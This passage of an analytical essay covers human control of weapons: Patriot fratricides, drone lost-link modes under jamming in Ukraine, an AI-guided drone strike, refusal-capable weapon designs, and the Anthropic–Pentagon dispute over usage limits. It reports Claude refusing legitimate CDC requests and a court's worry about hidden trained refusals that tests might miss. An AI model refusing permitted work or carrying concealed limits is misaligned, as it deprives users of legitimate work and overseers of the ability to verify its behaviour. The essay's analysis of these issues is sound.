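The Army had made this worse after the 1991 war by reducing its crews' training and experience level. It drilled crews in fixed procedures rather than in judging doubtful cases, and its personnel system moved people on before they became proficient. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised weapon fully automatic in practice. The crew still has a veto but cannot use it well.

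This was a review after the event, not a controlled experiment, and Hawley was not a neutral observer because he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. The term "bias" can mislead here because it suggests a lapse by individuals. Hawley's team was careful not to put too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them.

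Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had very little time or information to overrule the software. He puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the system. They left operators' feedback until late, when changes were expensive, and did not correct known faults. For instance, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not fix the problem or cover it in training.

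He is probably right about information, because an operator who sees only the symbol the software has assigned has little basis for disagreeing with it. But the Tornado case suggests that he underrates training. The software would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited, so they did not need to work out that the track was an aircraft. Training could have taught them when it was safe to wait.

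### The cost of slower control

Automation also worked as the Army wanted. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the war provided no evidence of how many people might have died because of the slower procedure.

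In 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception. More recently, a drone that evaded American defences killed six soldiers in Kuwait (ABC News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, 2026). Both cases show how deadly it could be if slow human control let an attack through, though neither shows that slow human control caused the deaths. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot.

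The case for automation is clearer for the Phalanx, one of the ship guns described earlier. An operator can switch it to automatic because it is a last-ditch defence at short range. The missile may be only seconds away, so the gun could fire too late if someone had to approve each shot. The ship's crew can also try to keep friendly aircraft out of the small area it covers. Patriot reaches much further, into airspace that friendly aircraft have to use, so automatic mode puts them at greater risk.

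People also make fatal mistakes when the decision is theirs. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding traces part of the error to the display, which did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out under pressure.

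In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s and hit one. Investigators said that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that calls to cease fire went unheeded or unheard.

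### What changed afterwards

The Army replaced the launcher-standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In the notation above, this puts A back into the formula, so an order to ready the launchers no longer has the effect of an order to fire. The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how to check.

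Commanders in Britain recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The evidence that the American changes worked is limited. Hawley's team demonstrated a new form of training with soldiers from a Patriot unit and reported positive results. Units could then buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal also quotes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who concluded from a later Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

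By 2017, according to Hawley, training was still not substantially longer, and operators did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. Tests of software upgrades continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the planned scenario. He gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so it is unclear from his account whether such incidents had become less common. The Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

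## What drones do when the link to the operator is lost

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications, but they were still at the controls. When a drone loses its radio link, its operator can no longer see or steer it, and it does whatever its builders programmed for that case. Lost links are common in the war in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

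### Five responses to a lost link

Builders can choose among five basic responses or chain several together.

| Response | Who chooses what to attack | Human check that remains | Software check that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No attack | The crew decides whether to launch again | A lock on the warhead, limits on the route |
| Loiter and wait | No attack while it waits | The operator's decision, if the link comes back | A timer that ends the wait |
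| Land or self-destruct | No attack | None | A check on what lies below |
| Continue to a chosen target | A person, before the link failed | The earlier choice, which nobody can now withdraw | The visual lock on the target, and any constraints the builders kept |
| Search for a new target | The software | The earlier choice of area, target types and launch time | Certainty thresholds, time and area limits, and any constraints the builders kept |

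A drone that returns home is fail-safe for the enemy's side, but it may carry a live explosive back towards its own troops. A drone that loiters must eventually do something else, because its battery runs down. If its builders programmed it to search for targets after ten minutes of waiting, it is still a weapon that searches for targets, despite the delay. Self-destruction prevents an attack but can still hurt people below.

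To compare the two responses that end in an attack, let H mean that a human chose this particular target. As before, P means that an attack is proposed, C that the constraints allow it, and S that there is a stop order.

link working: attacks = P and H and C and not S

continuing: attacks = P and H and C

searching: attacks = P and C

As with the hospital robot, the stop order no longer appears in either lost-link formula. C remains only if the builders program the drone to call the machine-ethics component in those modes.

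A drone that continues toward a locked target after losing the link is acting on a human decision that is already getting old. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so little can change between the lock and the impact. From 2 kilometres it takes 72 seconds, which leaves more time for the situation to change. A drone that is still searching has no such decision to rely on. People have approved only a place and a category of target, and they may never learn which object the software picked. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made the same distinction, basing its rule on lost communications on whether a person had already selected the target.

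### How jamming moved guidance on board

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The software stores an image of the target and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the target moves. The institute describes the Ukrainian effort as a response to drones losing their signal. It says these drones could not tell targets apart on their own, so a person still had to choose the target.

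With what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, a weapon carries on and hits the target if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive, described it this way to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In October 2026, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* reported on a test near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. A pilot steered a drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car on his monitor and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew the rest of the way itself. The test shows how control passes from pilot to software, but a test on a single car is little evidence of how often the lock holds in battle.

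The most widely repeated figures on effectiveness come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It also describes this as three to four times the success rate, which is right only if the starting rate is near 20 per cent, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic. It notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces may accept a hit within a "reasonable radius".

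Other claims support the same conclusion but are hard to check. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, a figure that means little without the starting number. The Fourth Law says that its guidance module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said in August 2026 that drones can finish a mission after jamming has cut the link. His regiment uses such weapons and doesn't sell them, but it is fighting in the war, so he isn't a neutral source either.

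Ukraine's purchases suggest that its army believed in AI guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, though Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Ukraine had published no such target.

Russia has also added AI to its attack drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites an operator of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, who said he could switch on a feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Footage can mislead viewers about whether a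 drone is steering itself. The Lancet's maker credited the drone with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian boats, but Ukrainian specialists who examined a strike video told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

### Systems that select their own targets

Evidence about drones that choose their own targets is much thinner. One account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers in 2024 with no human direction. He called the setting "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that the drones had no connection, sent no video, and would kill everything they saw. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian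 embassy and said there were ten quadcopters.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the test at the front near Bakhmut and puts the toll at two soldiers, but adds the caution "if true". The caution is warranted because a drone without a video link sends back no picture of what it attacked. Kokhanovskyy also said his company had not repeated the trial. The CSIS study of March 2025 stated that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", so either its interviewees didn't know about the test or nobody counted one trial as battlefield use.

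Ukrainian specialists took apart captured Russian V2U drones and found no components for an operator's link, but did find a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025. CSIS also cites the drones' behaviour in flight, including independent target selection and coordination through visual markings, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The missing radio parts show that nobody could have steered the drones after launch, but not how the drones chose their targets, since a drone on a fixed route needs no radio either.

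Ukraine has been testing too. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces were trying out self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Many outlets reported that its software had picked the target, but nearly all of them relied on one New York Times article of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Kramer reported that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that near the station it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall before reaching the target.

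Some details changed as outlets repeated the story. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reported that the drone "struck a gas station". Kramer reported Bondar's view that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* kept her condition that the findings must hold up, but Hindustan Times reported her as saying that it was the first. CSIS's report on Russia also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case was the first depends heavily on what counts as documented.

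The recovered hardware is the best-supported part of the story. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin, a small commercial board. But neither was the drone that killed the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the story, notes that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the story.

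All the information about what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. They said that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. They also said that the computer was unencrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code that showed which objects it had learned to attack. The code is the decisive evidence, because a drone on a programmed route could also lack antennas, and the computer could have served only for navigation. Ukraine's interest in the story doesn't make it false, but readers outside the investigation have to take the reading of the code on trust.

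Nvidia called the board a consumer-grade product and said that it doesn't sell it in Russia, though resellers do. The company could identify its hardware from a photograph, but not the program loaded onto it.

In a separate claim three days after the strike, the head of the regional administration announced the first confirmed interception of an AI-equipped Molniya. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the standard version needs an operator and a radio link. If the officials are right about the new version, its builders removed the link, so its only mode was one that another drone would use as a fallback. Recognising propane tanks lets the program find a target but places no ethical limit on the attack, and nothing in the officials' account suggests that the program checked for people nearby.

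### The enemy decides which mode applies

Most fallback modes in engineering respond to accidents, but an opponent can deliberately cause the failure that puts a weapon into its fallback mode. Arkin's override, which releases a weapon from its constraints, needs two authorised people and leaves a record. If a drone's lost-link mode doesn't apply those constraints, an opponent can bypass them by jamming the link, without either authorised person.

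A crew that jams a drone's link usually wants to stop the drone and has no reason to want it choosing its own targets. The crew may have no way of knowing how the builders programmed the drone to respond. If it responds by searching for targets, it may do so without anyone on either side having decided that it should start at that moment. The builder wrote that mode and the commander accepted it by launching, perhaps while thinking mainly of the normal one.

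In this invented example, an army requires a human to confirm every attack by radio just before impact. It launches 100 attacks. The enemy jams the radio link in 70 of them before the operator can answer, and the operator approves the other 30.

| Lost-link design | Attacks a human confirms | The other 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 30 | No attack |
| Continues to the chosen target | 30 | A human chose the target but did not confirm the attack |
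| Searches for a target | 30 | The software chooses |

In every row, 30 attacks require an operator's confirmation. If the enemy improves its jamming and jams 90 drones, that number falls to 10, even though nobody has changed the code or the rules of engagement. Only the fail-safe design guarantees that no strike happens without confirmation. With the continuing design, the army could still truthfully say that a person chose each target, provided the drone held its lock. With the searching design, it could make neither claim, and the written requirement would apply to less than a third of what the weapon does.

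A commander who expects heavy jamming should judge a drone mainly by its lost-link mode. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the decision to use its AI guidance. To test such a claim, an inspector would have to find out what a drone does if it loses its link before the operator has chosen a target. This requires examining the software, because a drone that holds a lock on the operator's target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own target.

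### When an order to abort cannot arrive

People can fulfil the duty to call off an unlawful attack only if they can still reach the weapon. Horowitz notes that people cannot recall a munition that searches for targets after it is launched, and that the same was true of radar-homing missiles in the 1980s. Such a missile switched on its seeker and struck the radar it found, even if the radar stood on top of a school. However, a drone that can search for many minutes leaves more time for the situation to change than a missile that arrives quickly.

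Once the link is lost, the crew can't order an abort, so limits they set before launch have to stop the attack instead. A time limit is the most reliable of these because an onboard clock needs no outside signal. It also restricts how far the drone can go before it disarms. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must disarm itself six minutes after losing its link can't attack anything more than 10 kilometres from where the link failed.

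An area limit can match the local geography better, for instance by keeping the drone out of a town, but it depends on the drone's estimate of its position. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the operator's link. According to the Ukrainian officials, the Zaporizhzhia drones compared the camera's view with stored terrain images, but that method can also produce errors. If the position estimate could be off by 300 metres, the programmed boundary has to lie at least 300 metres inside the real one.

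Self-deactivation means the drone makes its warhead safe or destroys itself when it reaches a time limit or the edge of a set perimeter. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that the chair of the UN expert group asked in April 2026 for timely deactivation and a defined perimeter. A drone without a link has to deactivate in time and enforce the perimeter itself.

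None of these limits can adjust to new information. An operator with a working link can stop an attack because an ambulance has pulled up, but a timer runs for the same time regardless. The limits also restrict where a drone may attack, but not where it might crash. The Insider reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get around a building near the gas station. A boundary drawn tightly around the station would not have protected the people beside that building.

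Self-destruction also makes an audit harder. A drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to another article in Small Wars Journal (2026), so its onboard memory may hold the only record of what the software did. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the memory of some drones because those drones had failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the data. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its own drone software so that Russia can't copy it. The precaution is sensible, but it would also keep investigators from reading the software.

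### The case against fail-safe drones, and the replies

An enemy can disable a fail-safe drone by jamming its link to the operator. War on the Rocks makes the general point that weapons that rely on outside signals are vulnerable, and Horowitz calls the ability to operate without them "an absolute necessity" where jamming is heavy. A drone with no radio link also doesn't reveal its operator's position, which matters because operators have become prime targets.

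Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, "we've lost", because software decides in microseconds while human control can take minutes or longer. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells these drones, but his country also might lose the war.

The argument from jamming is sound, but it mostly supports letting a drone continue to a target that a person has already chosen. The gains that CSIS reports come from navigation in the final approach, so they are not evidence that letting the software choose the target would add much. Azhnyuk's point about speed is strongest for intercepting incoming drones, where seconds count, and weak for attacking a stationary target such as a gas station.

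Another way to keep the link is to run it through fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russia was the first to do this at scale, using drones that trail a cable so that the operator can still see the video feed and veto the drone's actions. Russian forces have also used mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. Neither method solves the problem completely. Horowitz asks what happens if somebody cuts the cable, and for that case the drone still needs a lost-link mode.

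A Ukrainian developer told the BBC that AI might fail to distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may be wearing the same uniform (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Horowitz argues more broadly that commanders have strong incentives to get these weapons right because their own lives depend on them. This incentive works well for preventing drones from missing or attacking their own side, but it does much less to protect civilians on the enemy's side, who have no say in whether the drone is ready.

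Some experts argue the opposite, that weapons should have to carry AI, because a drone with a camera can at least decide before it strikes, while a shell falls on whatever is there. The comparison is fair for a drone that can recognise an ambulance and turn away, provided its builders put that check into the mode the drone is in when it arrives. In a heavily jammed area, that will usually be the lost-link mode.

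## Whether built-in limits may stand against an order

When a weapon's radio link works, an officer can order an attack that its software forbids, so someone must have final authority. Arkin's release override gives that authority to two people in the chain of command. Other designers would let the weapon stop the most obvious violations. In 2026 the question of who may lift a restriction also reached the courts, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its product in fully autonomous weapons.

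### Minimally just AI

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian defence researchers, want weapons to stop an ordered attack when they detect something the law protects. They call the idea minimally just AI, or MinAI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz 2018), they give the examples of a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses and a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. They ask why a weapon with an advanced seeker could not recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort.

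MinAI checks a short list that programmers fix in the code: protected symbols, protected places, signals of surrender, and signs that people are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Arkin's ethical governor, by contrast, tries to work out everything that is permissible, including proportionality, so Galliott and Scholz call it the most advanced step towards a "maximally-just" system. MinAI never picks a target and can only block attacks that people have ordered, so a missile with MinAI need not be an autonomous weapon system.

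Let O mean that a person has ordered the attack, D that the software detects a protected object or behaviour in the target area, and E that the planners expected it there. In simplified form:

attacks = O and not (D and not E)

The formula includes E because Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to stop only for a protected object that is *unexpected*. Their article describes no button for overruling the weapon during an attack, but planners can get the same result beforehand. If they believe the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, they can list the symbol as expected, and the weapon will strike. The weapon keeps a log for later review.

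MinAI therefore protects against surprises and mistakes more than against deliberate crimes. An officer who wanted to bomb a working hospital could list it in the target data as an expected object, and the software would not stop the attack. An auditor who examined only the weapon would miss that entry.

The article also sets no level of certainty at which the weapon should stop, so an engineer would have to choose one. Suppose an army orders 1,020 attacks and an unexpected protected object is present in 20 of them. If the software detects 90 per cent of these objects and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other attacks, it stops 18 attacks correctly and 20 wrongly. If the required certainty were higher, the weapon would stop fewer attacks wrongly but hit more protected objects.

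A damaged seeker is another source of doubt. Galliott and Scholz argue that if the enemy damages the seeker in self-defence, the target isn't behaving like a humanitarian object, so the weapon no longer needs to check for one. This doesn't follow, because a gun crew next to a hospital can fire at an incoming missile, and the weapon would still need to check for the hospital. A weapon built on this reasoning would not be fail-safe, since it would attack after its check had failed.

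### Fakes, false refusals and control

An enemy could paint red crosses on its vehicles to make MinAI weapons turn away. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, and that it may backfire. The symbol is easy to spot, so an army could watch for it over a wide area and check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Once the army has exposed a fake, planners can mark it as expected so that the weapons don't turn away from it. This works for a building but much less well for a truck that was painted an hour ago.

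Subtler tricks exploit the way image-recognition software works. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like wear on a stop sign, and the software classified it as a speed-limit sign every time. The same method might hide a red cross from a weapon, or make the weapon detect one that people can't see. Galliott and Scholz point to a second team that repeated the set-up and found no errors. That team used a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene, while the first team gave its software cropped pictures. The second result is a fair reply to the first experiment, but it doesn't rule out better tricks, and Galliott and Scholz call for further research.

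Galliott and Scholz also want governments to share the software and its training images, so that people everywhere can test and harden them. Open code would make an outside audit much easier, though it would also let an enemy test fakes against it. Adding MinAI to an existing weapon would trigger a new legal review under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Galliott and Scholz accept that reviewers, who have usually assumed that people make the decisions, would also have to examine decisions made inside the weapon.

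The article responds to concerns about false refusals and the loss of human control by arguing that a MinAI weapon does very little. It interprets less than a governor like Arkin's, and its moral choices stay closer to the people who designed and operate it. It can't start an attack, so humans lose control only when it refuses one. A refusal can still lead to deaths if the attack was meant to save a patrol under fire. The article presents a concept and reports no trials, so it doesn't show how often a real MinAI weapon would refuse wrongly.

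### The refusal dilemma

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has carried a more general version of the problem. A weapon that cannot refuse will carry out unlawful orders, while one that can refuse is partly outside command. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Officers sometimes order attacks that are unlawful, or that become unlawful after the order.
2. A weapon that cannot refuse carries out those orders along with the rest.
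3. A weapon that can refuse will sometimes stop an attack against the will of the officer who ordered it.
4. An officer who cannot make a weapon attack does not fully command it.
5. Every weapon either can refuse or cannot.

It follows that every weapon will either carry out unlawful orders or be partly outside command.

The second premise is also true of a rifle, but a rifle needs a soldier to fire it. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and, as Matthias noted, they sometimes disobey them.

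The fourth premise matters most because it leaves open whose command the weapon escapes. If the army's leaders approved the list of prohibitions, a weapon that stops at a red cross is following their standing order over a later one from a more junior officer. It is outside that officer's command but still under the army's. The argument is more troubling when the weapon mistakes a lawful target for a protected one, because nobody ordered it to spare lawful targets.

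An override doesn't remove the dilemma, because the people who hold Arkin's two keys, or who enter MinAI's target data, can still make the weapon carry out an unlawful order. Designers can choose how many people must agree, how long it takes them, and what record they leave. The case for a limit that nobody can lift is strongest where firing is hardly ever lawful, as with people surrendering. It is much weaker for proportionality, where the software is more likely to be wrong and an officer may well know better.

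### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

How much authority a weapon's software should have depends partly on how good its decisions are. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to measure this. According to *ASIMOV*, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is to perform in it, judged by "military operational values". Both measures are needed because a perfect score on an empty firing range would be little evidence of how a system would perform in a street market.

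The agency announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach. CoVar received $8 million. Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales received another contract, which ASU News called a multiyear award. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports that the programme is also intended to create an "ethical autonomy language" in which testers can describe how difficult a scenario is. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the planned measure to Technology Readiness Levels, the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity.

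According to Keller, the programme has two phases over 24 months, so it would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA has published the programme's aims, call for proposals and contract awards, but apparently no benchmark scores or test results. Even a good score would not resolve the dilemma, because a benchmark can show how often a system judges correctly but not whether an officer should be able to overrule it.

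### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (a general-purpose program that writes text and can carry out tasks with other software). US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, and later received Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin.

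In autumn 2025 the Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The main events after that were:

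| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the term |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the Department will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
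| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Anthropic's main argument on weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, quotes the company's warning that such use "would endanger America's warfighters and civilians". Amodei also said that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.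 The company also gave a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

The Department objected to a supplier having any such say. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond the law. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. That would resemble a two-key rule with a private company holding one key, and a Patriot crew with one minute to decide would not have had time to call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

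The Department did not say it had such a weapon in mind. Its spokesman said in February that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as WFMD reported. The two sides were still far apart, because "all lawful uses" makes the law the only limit, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The Department can also revise its own policy on them. The company valued its term, and the Department objected to it, because it would have remained in force after such a revision.

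OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. According to press coverage that Judge Lin cites, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". He was criticising a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his remark is weak evidence about the deal. The phrase "safety layer" suggests software rather than a contract term, but it doesn't show what the software blocks or who can switch it off. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. By May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

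### Two designations, two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems, and from its contractors' work on them, because the product might endanger national security. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process.

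Her factual findings matter most for an audit. The Department had first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is on the Department's systems, and can't see what users type. A deployed model is static and is updated only by replacing it with a newly trained one. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

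The government then shifted its argument to what Anthropic might do before delivery. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's summary of the new claim, that the company would secretly build in limits that the Department's tests might not catch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in Washington.

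The D.C. Circuit applied the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" and, as the majority read it, requires no bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan report that quotes the opinion, explains that the case depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary.

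The majority relied partly on two incidents that Judge Lin had read differently. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit treated this as an assertion that the operation would break the terms of use. Judge Lin found that the record didn't show what the concern was, and that before the designation Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

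The worry about hidden limits is technically sound, because no set of test prompts can cover every input a model might receive. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others'. A company that states its restrictions openly at least tells the customer what to test for. The refusals at the disease agency support the Department on the narrower point that a well-meant safeguard can also block legitimate work.

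Commentators outside the courts disagreed about who should bear the risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the Department, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the Department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's summary of their brief.

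As of the latest reports, from 20 November 2026, the D.C. Circuit's ruling was in force and the request for a rehearing was undecided. The government had opposed the request two days earlier, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

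Michael said on television that day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". In the same interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covered much more than the two restrictions Judge Lin described as the remaining disagreement.

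### Contract terms, trained refusals and technical blocks

People on both sides spoke of restrictions "in" Claude, but a supplier can restrict a model in three quite different ways.

| Restriction | How it works | Who can lift it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model for a stated purpose | The supplier, by agreeing to a change; the customer can also break the promise | The customer, from its own records; others only if it gives them access |
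| Trained refusal | Training makes the model likely to decline certain requests | Whoever can retrain or replace the model, usually the supplier | Anyone who can run enough test prompts, though tests can miss cases |
| Technical block | Separate software stops a request or an answer | Whoever administers that software | Anyone with access to its code, settings and logs |

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was a contract term. Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the contract would not have blocked the use, and Anthropic might never have found out. The D.C. Circuit's opinion begins with Anthropic's refusal to relax "contractual prohibitions", but its argument about manipulation concerns refusals trained into the model. A company could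 remove either kind of restriction and keep the other.

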